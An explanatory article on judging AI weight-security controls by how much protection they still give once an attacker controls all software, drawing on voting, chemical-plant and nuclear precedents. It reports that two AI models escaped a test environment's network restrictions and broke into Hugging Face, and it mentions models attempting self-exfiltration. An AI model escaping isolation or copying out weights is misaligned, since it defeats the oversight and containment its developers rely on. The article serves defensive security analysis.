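# Classifying weight security controls by their dependence on software correctness

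## Model weights, the software around them, and three kinds of protection

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model acquires in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model on their own hardware without the developer's knowledge, so the companies that build the most capable models protect the weights with security controls, which are measures meant to prevent, limit or reveal theft. Some controls are walls and locks, and some are rules for staff, but most are programs or depend on a program working as intended. A password check, for instance, keeps strangers out only until one of them finds a flaw in its code. Classifying controls by their dependence on software correctness means working out how much protection each one would still provide if an attacker had taken over all of the software.

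### What a thief would carry off

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, gives two reasons for concentrating on the weights. First, they contain the result of everything expensive about a model: the data, the improvements in method and the computing power. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Second, a thief who has the weights needs only enough computing power to run the model, which is cheap by comparison, and the architecture, the plan by which the weights fit together. RAND thought a thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

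RAND's other reason is practical. Many engineers have to know a model's architecture, which is small enough to memorize and take out of the building. Weights are far too large to memorize, and most people who work with them never need to read them in full.

The size of a model's weights is the number of parameters times the bytes used to store each one. In the common 16-bit formats, each parameter takes two bytes, so one trillion parameters take up 2 terabytes. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, describes a shift from 32-bit and 64-bit numbers to 16-bit and increasingly 8-bit ones, which saves time, memory traffic and power. The shift also makes theft slightly easier, because at 8 bits the same trillion parameters fit in 1 terabyte. RAND still counts size as an advantage for the defender, because terabytes on their way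 out are easier to notice or stop than a page of text.

Encryption protects weights on a disk or a cable, but not while they are in use. To produce an answer, an accelerator (a chip built for this arithmetic, such as a GPU) must multiply incoming numbers by the unencrypted weights. Methods for calculating on encrypted data exist, but they are far too slow for models of this size. Guo and Tomlinson note that the accelerator must often reload the weights for each token (a word or part of a word) the model generates, so the weights must stay accessible to its circuits, and therefore exposed, for as long as the model is in service.

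The most careful design available reduces the exposure of the weights but does not eliminate it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force, calls for data to be encrypted whenever it enters or leaves the accelerator and readable only inside it. The weights are then readable in the accelerator's memory and computing cores, and the draft's requirements include tamper protection for those parts. In a more ordinary setup, the readable weights also pass through the memory of the host, the server that contains the accelerator, where the host's software can access them.

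### The software between the weights and the outside

That software comes in layers. The layer closest to the weights is the application, which loads them, feeds in requests and returns answers. Developers build it on large shared libraries such as PyTorch, and usually put a gateway in front of it to route requests and filter inputs and outputs. The application has to handle the weights, so whoever takes control of it can generally read them too.

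Below the application is the operating system. Its kernel, the core that has full rights over the machine, keeps programs out of each other's memory and files, and an attacker who controls the kernel can read whatever those programs hold. The kernel is also a big target. The Linux project patched more than a thousand kernel vulnerabilities in a single month, according to prepared remarks by Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported. Every one of those was an open hole until somebody closed it, and nobody knows how many are left. (Officials had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploit such flaws.)

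Many data centres run a hypervisor below the operating system. It divides one physical machine into several virtual machines and can ordinarily read all of their memory. Guo and Tomlinson warn of breakout attacks, in which an intruder escapes from a virtual machine, or from a lighter partition called a container, and reaches the host.

Drivers are programs that an operating system uses to control devices. They commonly run inside the kernel, so a flaw in an accelerator's driver can be as bad as a flaw in the kernel itself. Network cards, storage drives and accelerators also contain small processors that run firmware, which is software stored in the device. Firmware is a boundary case because some of it is very hard to change. It can matter more than its size suggests. For example, AI clusters use network cards that fetch data directly from another machine's memory, because training needs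 the speed, and these transfers largely bypass the operating system.

Some of the software around the weights is easy to overlook. A typical server has a management controller, a separate chip with its own firmware, which lets administrators restart or reinstall the machine remotely, even while its main processor is off. Switches, which pass traffic between machines, also run operating systems, and settings in that software determine which machines can reach which others. An orchestrator such as Kubernetes or Slurm starts programs across the whole cluster, and anyone who controls it can start their own program on the machines that hold the weights.

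Software low in the stack can usually read and alter what runs above it, so an attacker who breaches a low layer can get past many of the controls above it without defeating each one separately. For example, the file permissions, audit log and monitoring program on a server commonly depend on the same kernel, so one kernel flaw can defeat all three even though they are listed as separate controls.

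### The attacker at Security Level 5

Whether an attacker could compromise every layer depends on who the attacker is. RAND paired five security levels with five grades of attacker. A system at Level 1 should withstand amateurs, one at Level 2 professionals looking for easy targets, and one at Level 3 criminal syndicates and insiders. A system at Level 4 should withstand the routine operations of leading state hacking organisations, and one at Security Level 5 (SL5) the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

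These levels rest on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and 6 people from national security agencies. Its scores for what each grade of attacker can do are rough averages of their opinions. RAND also treats the grades as points on a continuum, so there is no sharp break between a strong Level 4 attacker and a weak Level 5 one.

For the top grade, Thiergart and colleagues assume an operation comparable to about 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public. It can spend years and up to $1 billion, and it has a state's infrastructure and the access that the state has built up over decades. Besides network attacks, the draft's threat model covers bribed or planted insiders, tampering with hardware before delivery, break-ins and the interception of unintended signals. It also covers AI models that try to copy themselves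 out, although version 0.1 has no measures specific to them.

The draft also differs from RAND's 2024 work in the kind of developer it aims to protect. RAND assumed that a frontier model must be available online to customers, which limits how far a developer can isolate it. Thiergart and colleagues focus on a laboratory close to fully automating its own AI research, where the model's value comes mostly from internal use. Such a laboratory can consider an air gap, meaning no network connection to the outside. The draft places Weight Enclaves within the isolated network. These are smaller isolated subnetworks that hold the weights and the systems that use them directly, with as little software as possible.

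Less software means fewer flaws, but the absence of known flaws offers little assurance against attackers who are years ahead of the public state of the art, because they may have found many that no defender knows about. A cautious planner therefore starts by assuming full software compromise, meaning that the attacker controls every software layer on the host or network.

### Evidence for assuming the worst about software

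Recent tests make that assumption look less extreme. On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network it had built. The network had solid security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models compromised it in every completed run without human help. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. Until April, no model had got through AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network.

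The time and money required are perhaps more striking. AISI had spent five months on the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC had reviewed the design. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and $168 of model use, over 12 runs. For the earlier GPT-6 Astra, the median was 42.6 hours and $429, over 11 runs.

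The conditions favoured the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out three of them: no security team was watching, an error in the setup gave the model a head start, and AISI had switched off the safeguards that restrict the public version. The lack of defenders is the most serious reservation, because a real developer would have people on watch and a noisy intruder might not get 15 hours. The missing safeguards matter least here, since a state with its own model would switch them off. The target was also an ordinary enterprise network, which an intruder can take over without touching the firmware of any network card, so the result does not show that every layer can be breached.

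Other results point to limits. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports tests of the model on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none in the top class, "elite". Plenty of software still holds against a model working alone, but the SL5 attacker also has a thousand experts to direct the model. The attacker's budget of $1 billion would pay for about six million runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price.

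OpenAI places GPT-6.2 Astra at its "Critical" level for cyber capability, and AISI considers that its results support the rating. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a stated goal. In one incident outside the test range, two OpenAI models got past the network restrictions around a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed the incident in July 2026 and later put the number of compromised services at four, as Alspach (2026) reported in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*.

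None of this proves that all software will be compromised, and the assumption may be too harsh for a few small programs with mathematical proofs of correctness. It is still useful for two reasons. First, nobody has to estimate the chance that a particular program contains an undiscovered flaw, an estimate no one could defend. Second, a developer that is too pessimistic about its software wastes money, while one that is too optimistic may lose the weights, and a stolen copy can't be recovered.

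### What is left without the software

Some protection survives, and it comes from physics, from hardware logic or from human procedure.

A control rests on physics when the equipment as built cannot perform the forbidden act, whatever instructions any machine receives. Thiergart and colleagues call for a physical limit on bandwidth at the boundary of each Weight Enclave, to keep the weights in even if other security measures fail. If the only line out of a room has a fixed maximum bit rate, an attacker who controls every computer in the room still cannot exceed it. That rate sets the minimum time needed to send out two terabytes of weights.

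Hardware logic means circuits whose behaviour the manufacturer fixed in the chip and no program can rewrite. The draft's example is memory isolation under the control of the accelerator. The host asks to read the accelerator's memory, the accelerator refuses, and nothing in the host's operating system can overrule the refusal. (This counts as hardware logic only if circuits do the refusing. If the accelerator's firmware does it, the control has merely moved to a smaller piece of software.)

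The draft's example of a human procedure is two-person integrity, the rule that no one may be alone with a protected asset. Malicious code cannot physically replace the second person. People do take bribes, get tired and believe forged instructions, but an attacker cannot cause those failures by rewriting a program.

Security professionals more often sort controls into physical, technical and administrative ones, and NIST describes its own standards work in almost those words. These categories reflect what a control is made of, which helps in deciding which department pays for it and maintains it, but they do not show what the control depends on. A steel door with a badge reader is a physical control, yet in many buildings a server checks the badge against a list and releases the lock, so whoever controls the server can open the door. A data diode, a link built so that data can physically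 travel in only one direction, is classed as a technical control, as is a password check. But the diode can keep working after every password check on the site has failed, because one end has no transmitter.

Administrative controls split in the same way. Thiergart and colleagues list dual authorisation for critical operations under personnel security, next to two-person integrity. Dual authorisation could mean two people with two keys in front of a safe, or two clicks on a web page. An attacker who controls the web server can supply both clicks.

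## What counts as software, and what it means for a control to hold

The assumption that "the attacker controls all the software" doesn't specify whether code inside a processor counts as software, whether the attacker has one server or the whole site, or whether the thing to protect is two terabytes of weights or a short encryption key. Two competent people can therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same control without either making a mistake. An assessor should settle these questions in writing before looking at any control, because someone who settles them one control at a time may be tempted to choose whichever answers give the better result.

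### Where software ends

Applications and kernels are easy to classify as software. Developers change them all the time, and an attacker with the right access can change them too. Firmware is harder to classify, partly because the official definitions disagree. NIST's glossary defines software as programs and associated data that may change while they run, and firmware as programs and data that may not, so by that definition firmware is not software. But NIST's *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018) calls firmware "a type of software".

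A thief can rewrite a device's firmware and restart it, so it hardly matters whether the code can change while it runs. Regenscheid's *BIOS Protection Guidelines for Servers* treats malicious changes to the BIOS, the firmware that starts a server, as a significant threat because the BIOS has a privileged position. Thiergart and colleagues say that anyone who can modify an accelerator's firmware can disable its memory isolation, encrypted data paths and attestation (the cryptographic proof of what it is running), because the firmware implements all of them.

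A more useful rule is that anything an attacker can change by sending bits counts as software. The rule covers data as well as programs, so a firewall's rule table and a door system's list of valid badges are both software. It excludes anything that takes a screwdriver, a soldering iron or a replacement chip to change.

The rule also covers microcode, a layer inside a processor between the instructions that programs use and the physical circuits, which manufacturers can update without special equipment. In *Reverse Engineering x86 Processor Microcode*, Koppe, Kollenda and colleagues (2019) worked out how these updates functioned on two older families of AMD processors. They then wrote their own, including Trojans that an attacker could reach from within a web browser.

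AMD's more recent processors check a signature on each microcode update to keep attackers out, but in February 2025 AMD disclosed that the check was faulty. An attacker with administrator rights on a machine could load malicious microcode and break the protection of SEV-SNP, AMD's version of a trusted execution environment (TEE), a processor feature that encrypts a program's memory and isolates it from the rest of the machine. The Google researchers who found the flaw could forge signatures for any microcode, according to MiTAC's *AMD CPU Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (2025), though AMD knew of no real attack that used it. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) lists five generations of affected processors, Zen 1 to Zen 5, and says they need a new BIOS because updating the operating system alone does not fully fix them.

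Such a flaw can put weights at risk even when they are held in an accelerator. Thiergart and colleagues note that NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators depend on a TEE in the host's processor for memory isolation and code verification, so an attacker who defeats that TEE through microcode may also get past the accelerator's isolation.

The faulty check was in read-only memory, which nobody can rewrite by sending bits, but the attacker only needed to exploit it. Permanent code therefore still needs an argument that it is correct. AMD can change the microcode that the check protects by sending bits, and so can anyone who steals the signing key or finds a flaw in the check. A quick way to test whether a component can be changed like this is to see whether its manufacturer publishes updates for it.

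A chip that most people would call hardware can also count as software under the same test. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) takes its circuit layout from a configuration file, the bitstream, so changing the file changes the circuits. Cisco built its Trust Anchor module, which checks that a router or switch starts with genuine software, around an FPGA. CERT Coordination Center's *Cisco Trust Anchor module (TAm) improperly checks code* (2019) describes how an attacker with administrator access could get past the module by altering the bitstream. Combined with a flaw in Cisco's web interface, the attack worked remotely and had persistent effects. Kataria, Housley and colleagues (2019), in *Defeating Cisco Trust Anchor*, showed that reliable remote attacks were feasible on every such module that used one common FPGA model.

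Some firmware falls outside the rule. Open Security Architecture's *SC-51 Hardware-based Protection* reproduces a NIST control under which hardware blocks all writing to the firmware until authorised staff disable the block by hand. While the block is on, no stream of bits can change the firmware, provided that the switch interrupts the write signal itself rather than setting a flag for another program to read. The firmware may still contain flaws, and its protection depends on whoever operates the switch.

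The rule is arguably too harsh on signed firmware. Thiergart and colleagues require accelerators to reject any firmware without the manufacturer's signature, even when the request comes from a host with full privileges. If the check works, assuming the attacker controls the firmware is too pessimistic. An assessor who trusts the check can record two verdicts, one with the firmware counted as software and one without, and name the signature check as the reason they differ.

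### How far the compromise reaches

The narrowest assumption is that the attacker controls all the software on a single server, including its firmware, while the defender still controls everything outside it. A wider assumption adds the other servers and the switches on the same network. A third adds the management systems that administrators use to install software and change settings. The widest also includes monitoring devices, such as log servers, traffic monitors and alarm panels.

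Management systems should count as software, though people tend to leave them out. NVIDIA warns that the management controllers in servers often run third-party firmware outside normal security monitoring. An intruder who compromises one gains lasting access to every system that controller manages, and the defender may be unable to detect it. The security company Eclypsium has worked with NVIDIA to demonstrate this kind of blind spot. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) presents an infrastructure compromise that could affect a model and its reasoning without being visible to traditional security controls.

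The widest scope is the sensible default against an SL5 attacker. An assessor who wants to exclude the management or monitoring systems needs a physical reason, such as the absence of any cable between them and the rest, and a separate box on the network diagram is not enough. The narrower scopes are still useful for identifying which controls would contain an intruder who has compromised only one server so far.

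### What the control protects

Thiergart and colleagues want to protect more than the weights. Their list of critical assets includes research, software, and the inputs and outputs of models, and they have separate requirements for cryptographic keys. An outbound rate cap, which limits how many bits per second can leave, protects large assets much better than small ones. At 1 megabit per second, stealing 2 terabytes of weights would take about six months, but stealing a 256-bit key would take less than a millisecond.

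The draft explicitly relies on this difference. Its cap depends on the weights being much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary, and where they aren't, the draft calls for other controls. For keys, it requires a dedicated secure element inside the accelerator that the host cannot read.

The same control can hold for one asset and fail for another, so it has to be judged separately for each. Under the draft, transfers too large for the cap travel on encrypted drives. A thief who has copied one of these drives needs only the 32-byte key to decrypt it, and a key that small can leak without exceeding the cap. The thief would then have the weights even though the cap worked as intended.

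### The four verdicts

A verdict applies to one control, one asset and one route out, under a stated boundary and scope. For example, a cap on traffic through a network cable does not stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building. The verdict also concerns only software, so a control with the best verdict can still be defeated by bribery or physical attack.

A control *holds* if an attacker who has all the software in scope cannot get the asset by that route, however long they try. It *holds up to a stated limit* if the attacker can take some of the asset, but no more than a stated amount in a stated time. It *detects only* if the attacker can take the asset but cannot avoid leaving evidence that reaches the defender. It *fails* if the attacker can take the asset without leaving such evidence.

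"Holds up to a stated limit" is meaningful only with a time horizon and a leak limit. Thiergart and colleagues want caps that make theft infeasible "within acceptable time scales", and they let each organisation decide what is acceptable. A cap of R bits per second lets out at most R × T bits in T seconds, and the control holds if that product is no larger than the leak limit. At 1 megabit per second, up to 324 gigabytes can leak in 30 days, or 16% of a 2-terabyte model. If the developer can tolerate the loss of 400 gigabytes, the cap holds for 30 days. Over a year, the same cap lets out up to 3.9 terabytes, nearly two complete copies of the model, so it fails.

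The leak limit should be well below the full size of the asset, since a thief may compress the data or find a use for part of it. The same goes for keys. A well-funded attacker who has 200 bits of a 256-bit key can feasibly try the remaining 2^56 possibilities.

### One control under different assumptions

Suppose a developer lists a limiter and an alarm on the only line out of a Weight Enclave as a single control. The limiter is an FPGA that passes 1 megabit per second and drops the rest, and administrators can send it a new configuration file over a separate management network. Further along the line, a meter that belongs to the monitoring system alerts the security room if traffic exceeds the cap. The asset is 2 terabytes of weights, with the same 30 days and 400 gigabytes as before.

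| The attacker controls | Verdict if the FPGA's configuration counts as hardware | Verdict if it counts as software |
|---|---|---|
| One server in the enclave | Holds up to the limit | Holds up to the limit |
| Every server and switch on the enclave's network | Holds up to the limit | Holds up to the limit |
| The management systems as well | Holds up to the limit | Detects only |
| The monitoring system as well | Holds up to the limit | Fails |

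In the middle column the verdict never changes, so an assessor who classifies FPGAs as hardware would wrongly conclude that the scope of the compromise makes no difference. In the right-hand column, an attacker who reaches the management network can load a file that removes the cap. If the underlying line carries 100 gigabits per second, the attacker can then take all the weights in under three minutes, which leaves security staff time to hear the alarm but little time to respond. If the attacker also controls the monitoring system, no alarm will sound.

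For a 256-bit key, every verdict in the table becomes "fails". The key fits easily within the permitted traffic, so the limiter doesn't drop it and the meter doesn't report it.

### Software independence in voting

Engineers have a method for finding "hackable" safeguards in industrial plants, but the closest formal precedent for this classification comes from elections. In the mid-2000s, many American voters used touch-screen machines that stored votes only in electronic memory. The software may well have been correct, but nobody could show that it was, and there was no separate record to check it against. *On the notion of “software independence” in voting systems* (Rivest and Wack, 2006) proposed a test. A voting system is software-independent if no unnoticed fault or alteration in its software could undetectably change an election's outcome.

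Rivest's *On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems* (2008), the journal version, adds a thought experiment in which an adversary can secretly replace any of the system's software, which is very close to full software compromise. The system is software-dependent if that adversary can rig the election without fear of detection.

Paper ballots that voters fill in and feed through an optical scanner pass the test. Malicious code in the scanner can miscount them, but officials can still count them by hand. Rivest and Wack distinguish a strong form of independence, in which officials can correct an error without a new election, from a weak form, in which they can only detect it. A touch-screen machine can fall into any of the three classes. It is software-dependent without paper, and weakly independent if it prints a record that serves only to reveal errors. If the law accepts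 that printout as an official ballot, the same machine running the same software is strongly independent.

Testing isn't enough to make a software-dependent machine trustworthy. Rivest points out that malicious code in a voting machine may get a signal from a voter and so behave well during a test. Malicious code in a security control could pass its tests the same way.

The idea caught on. The American voting-system guidelines adopted it in 2021 and extended it to hardware faults. When Jamroga, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *A Declaration of Software Independence*, tried to turn the definition into mathematics, though, they found it looser than it looked. They let an adversary replace a system's software S with any other software S′ while everything else behaves as it should. The system passes if every run with S′ either gives an outcome that the correct software could have given or fails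 an audit. (In their weaker versions, it is enough that an audit might catch the problem.)

The first difficulty was deciding what S includes. Jamroga and colleagues define it as the software that records votes, counts them and reports the result. They leave out the software that checks who may vote, and they assume that the auditors' software is trustworthy because anyone can write their own version and repeat the check on public data. A developer can't easily make the same argument for a traffic monitor, because the traffic passes only once, and if a compromised monitor discards the record, there is nothing left to check.

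Independence also turned out to be relative to the available audits, which have to be legal and affordable. A new forensic method could make a dependent system independent overnight. Worse, the original wording has no penalty for false alarms, so a system that rejects every result would pass. Feeble audits pass too. If auditors compare one random ballot with its scan and the software has altered 5% of the scans, they have a 5% chance of noticing. (Another gap, about software that breaks ties at random, has little bearing on theft.)

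They fix this by giving each system two numbers, both measured against the worst attack. The first, ε, is the greatest chance that the defender rejects a correct outcome, and the second, δ, is the greatest chance that the defender accepts a wrong one. Tossing a coin gives ε + δ = 1, so a useful audit needs a sum below 1. With trustworthy paper ballots, an automatic full recount has ε = δ = 0. An audit of a random sample that misses at most a share α of wrong outcomes has ε = 0 and δ = α.

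"Detects only" needs the same pair of numbers. Guards will stop listening to an alarm that rings all day, even though it technically detects every theft. A guard who inspects a random 1% of outgoing drives has a 1% chance of catching a single smuggled drive.

Another example from Jamroga and colleagues applies directly to weight security. Suppose a trusted official privately counts the paper ballots and compares the total with the machine's. The system is software-independent, but the official can announce a false result. Rivest and Wack had already suggested parallel notions such as "hardware-independence" and "poll worker-independence". A control over weights that relies on one guard needs to be judged on its dependence on that guard as well as its dependence on software.

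### Why detection is worth less for weights

Rivest and Wack relied on detection because they thought it unrealistic to prevent every software error on machines spread across the country and run largely by volunteers. With good paper ballots, this is reasonable, because a recount can correct an error found afterwards. Detecting the theft of model weights doesn't recover the stolen copy, so a security system that reliably reported each theft the next morning would satisfy the spirit of software independence without protecting the weights. Theft is also harder to detect afterwards than a wrong count, because the original weights are still there and there are no two totals to compare.

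This is why "detects only" ranks below both forms of "holds". Detection is much more useful when the alarm comes before the thief has taken enough of the weights. A cap that stretches a theft over six months gives staff time to find it and cut the connection, but the cap still has to be tight enough even if they don't.

Keys are a partial exception. A developer who learns that a key was stolen can replace it and re-encrypt everything. This protects any drive that leaves later, but not one the thief has already copied.

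## Tracing a control to the thing that enforces it

A control's name is a poor guide to whether the control depends on correct software. Names like "locked door" and "outbound limit" describe a purpose, and the part that enforces it may be several steps away from the part with the label. The assessor therefore has to trace each control to its enforcement point, which is the physical object, circuit or person that stops the forbidden act, and then look for software that could make it do the wrong thing.

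### Four questions for every control

The trace consists of four questions:

1. What physically stops the act?
2. What tells it when to act?
3. Who or what can change its settings?
4. What happens when it loses power or signal?

A control is software-dependent if an attacker can defeat it by controlling the answer to any one of these four questions, even if the other three have good answers.

The door with the badge reader now has an electric lock, and the room behind it is full of drives that hold weights. The answer to the first question is a steel bolt, but the answer to the second is the server that approves badges.

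A control can also depend on the software that supplies its settings. For example, the personnel database may automatically add new employees to the server's list of valid badges. Anyone who can add a fictitious employee to that database can then open the door, but a security diagram is unlikely to show the two systems together.

Some electric locks stay locked when the power fails, and others unlock so that people can get out in a fire. If a lock of the second kind runs on a supply that administrators can switch off remotely, an attacker can open the door by cutting the power, without touching the badge system. Some locks also fall back on an old copy of the access list when they lose their connection to the server, and that copy may include people who have left.

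The answer is often something that also depends on software, so the assessor has to ask the same questions about that. The trace ends at a part that nobody can change by sending bits, or at a person whose decision doesn't rest on what a computer displays. The best possible answers to "what tells it when to act?" and "who can change its settings?" are "nothing" and "nobody", as with a brick wall, which has no trigger or settings.

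A wiring diagram or an inspection of the device is much better evidence than a product brochure, because what the brochure calls a "hardware lock" may be a small computer in a metal box.

### How chemical engineers look for hackable safeguards

Chemical plants have used a version of this procedure for about a decade. It builds on process hazard analysis (PHA), in which a team goes through a plant section by section and considers what would happen if, say, the pressure rose too high or a flow reversed. For each scenario, the team lists the cause, the consequence and the safeguards. *Security process hazard analysis review* (Marszal, 2016) pointed out that the team judges whether the safeguards are adequate but usually doesn't consider that an attacker might have disabled all of them. Security PHA Review, which Edward Marszal later set out in a book with Jim McGlone, adds that possibility to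 the analysis.

The reviewers assume that an attacker has taken over the plant's control system. They take each scenario from the existing analysis and check whether the attacker could trigger its cause. A computer can close a valve or start a pump, so those causes are "hackable", but a worker turning a hand valve is not. If the cause is hackable, the reviewers check the safeguards until they find one that the attacker can't disable, then move on to the next scenario. If they find none, they either set a cybersecurity target that matches the severity of the consequence or recommend a safeguard that nobody can hack.

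*Security PHA Review*, a set of slides by Marszal, offers a quick rule that microprocessors are hackable and mechanical safety devices are not. In its example, an attacker targets a pumping station on an oil pipeline by overriding the high-pressure shutdown, the pressure reading and the flow alarm, closing a valve downstream and waiting for the pipe to burst. One remedy is to install pipe that can withstand more pressure than the pump can produce. Such a pipe needs no trigger, settings or power.

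The microprocessor rule is cruder than asking what an attacker can change by sending bits. A processor fails the rule even if its code is permanently fixed, and an FPGA could pass because it isn't a microprocessor, though it can do the same work.

Marszal also observed in 2016 that cyberattacks had rarely caused physical damage to process plants, even though most plants had little cybersecurity. Marszal credited safeguards that engineers had invented long before computers. This explanation is plausible, but the rarity of damage is weak evidence for it, because few capable attackers may have tried.

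### The hydrogen reactor

Marszal's main example is a reactor that removes impurities from a chemical by reacting them with hydrogen over several beds of catalyst. The reaction gives off heat, so the plant injects cool hydrogen between the beds. If the valve for that hydrogen closes, the next bed gets hotter, the reaction speeds up and releases more heat, and soon the later injections can't cool the reactor enough. The vessel and its pipes eventually melt open.

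The original analysis listed one cause and three safeguards, which looks reassuring until an attacker has the control system.

| Part | Its job | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Flow control loop | Keeps the cool hydrogen flowing | Closes the valve |
| Two operator alarms | Prompt staff to step in | Silences the alarms and freezes the display at the last normal reading |
| Programmable trip | Shuts a valve automatically in an emergency | Freezes its output so that the valve stays open |

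The alarms depend on software even though people respond to them. The operators learn about the reactor from the same system that the attacker controls, so they have no reason to act. A guard who watches for weight theft on a screen has the same weakness.

The cybersecurity target depends on how bad the accident would be. Marszal uses the four levels of the industrial standard IEC/ISA-62443, which are separate from RAND's five. If the likely result is a fire that kills one person, the example plant needs level 2, which its staff can reach with familiar measures. If a toxic cloud could kill several people outside the fence, the plant needs level 4, which most plants could reach only with difficult and expensive changes.

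In the toxic-cloud case, the team therefore looks for a safeguard that nobody can hack. The only suitable one is an analog duplicate of the programmable trip, which Marszal calls a "mimic". A pressure relief valve wouldn't prevent this accident. A more heat-resistant vessel wouldn't either, because a runaway reaction has no maximum temperature to design for.

The duplicate has its own temperature sensor, in the same protective sleeve as the existing one. An analog transmitter converts the temperature into a current between 4 and 20 milliamps, and a relay monitors the current. When the reading indicates danger, the relay opens a contact in the 24-volt circuit that holds the shutdown valve open, which cuts the power and closes the valve. The contact is in the wiring between the programmable controller and the valve, so once it opens, a hacked controller cannot keep the valve open.

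This design does well on the four questions. A valve stops the flow, an analog circuit triggers the valve, and the valve closes if it loses power. However, someone needs to check the settings on site. Many modern transmitters contain a microprocessor and accept new settings over their signal wires, and using one of those would make the control depend on software again.

The duplicate also shares the shutdown valve with the programmable trip, so a jammed valve would defeat both. That is a weakness against accidents, but an attacker can't exploit it just by hacking the programmable trip.

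With the duplicate in place, the review imposes no cybersecurity requirement for this scenario, because it stops at the first unhackable safeguard. That would be too lenient for weights, since relays sometimes fail and a patient attacker can wait until this one is out for maintenance. An assessor of weight security should also decide whether the unhackable safeguard is good enough by itself. Each route out of the building needs its own such safeguard, because a thief needs only one open route.

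### What nuclear regulators require

The reactor's safeguards failed together because they shared a control system. The IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, defines these common-cause failures as multiple component failures with shared root causes. Nuclear regulators have worried about them since at least 1969, when the US Atomic Energy Commission asked reactor manufacturers to examine their designs for such failures.

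A reactor's safety system typically has several identical channels, so that one can fail without disabling the system. If every channel runs the same program, though, one bug can stop them all. *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission for its own reviewers, warns of this danger wherever channels have identical designs, identical copies of software or unidentified dependencies. Its definition of software includes firmware and devices programmed with hardware description languages, such as FPGAs.

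*Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (Veil, 2023) gives the policy behind the guidance. A company that wants to install a digital system must look for ways a shared fault could disable it, analyse each one, and show that it can prevent or mitigate the failure or that the failure adds little risk. If a failure matters and other measures are inadequate, the company must provide a "diverse means", a different system that does the same job or another job that deals with the problem. It must also document why the same fault is unlikely to affect both the digital system and the diverse means. The control room also needs displays and manual controls that are independent of the digital system, unless the plant's design offers equivalent safety some other way.

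Several of the detailed criteria carry over well to weight security:

- Diverse parts of a system must not share power supplies, memory or communications modules whose failure could disable the safety function. The same goes for maintenance tools, which people easily forget when they ask who can change a control's settings.
- Manual controls should connect downstream of any equipment that the shared fault could affect. The relay contact in the hydrogen reactor follows the same principle.
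- A company may rule out a shared fault by testing, but the tests must cover every combination and sequence of inputs and every path through the logic. A device with just 64 on-off inputs has about 18 billion billion combinations. At a million tests per second, those alone would take over 580,000 years, so only very simple devices qualify.

The NRC also mentions a watchdog timer that doesn't depend on the system's software. The timer is a circuit that monitors a regular signal and puts the equipment in a safe state if the signal stops. It works well against a crash but is much less useful against an attacker, who can keep sending the signal while doing something else.

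The guidance as a whole deals with hidden design defects and largely leaves deliberate attacks to others. Its reviewers check only that security features don't interfere with safety, although they accept a one-way hardware device as a means of blocking electronic access. Requiring diversity is also weaker than requiring something other than software. Two programs by different companies are unlikely to contain the same bug, so the second may count as a diverse means, but an attacker who has found a separate flaw in each gets past both. Veil's memo confirms that the independent displays and manual controls don't have to be hardwired.

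US nuclear policy is moving towards more digital equipment. Headwaters Wire's *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance* (2026) reports a proposal to remove wording that seemed to stop plants from making digital changes to their reactor protection systems without prior approval. The NRC says the wording "gave a mistaken impression". The proposal is not yet final, and comments are due 30 days after publication on 20 November.

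### Why the odds don't multiply

Suppose five software layers protect a set of weights, and each would fail against 1% of attacks. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.01⁵, or 1 in 10 billion. Figures like this make a long list of controls look very strong.

Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures come from a cause that defeats all five, such as a flaw in the kernel they run on. The chance of that shared failure is 0.1 × 0.01, or 1 in 1,000. The chance that the layers all fail for separate reasons is 0.009 to the fifth power, about 6 in 100 billion, so the total is still about 1 in 1,000, ten million times the first estimate.

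Reliability engineers call the shared fraction beta (β). For n layers that each fail with probability p, the chance that all of them fail is roughly

P ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)^n

Extra layers shrink the second term but not the first. With fifty more layers on the same kernel, the answer would still be 1 in 1,000. For the shared term to be no larger than the 1 in 10 billion of the independent calculation, β would have to be at most 1 in 100 million, and it is hard to imagine evidence for such a number. Even the nuclear industry, which keeps detailed failure records, is still working on estimates for digital equipment. NRC's *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability*, published in June 2026, lists both common-cause failures and robust reliability estimates as challenges.

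The formula is a simplification, because a shared cause may defeat only two or three of the layers. Engineers have more detailed models for such cases. But against a deliberate attacker, the formula is more likely to be too optimistic, for two reasons.

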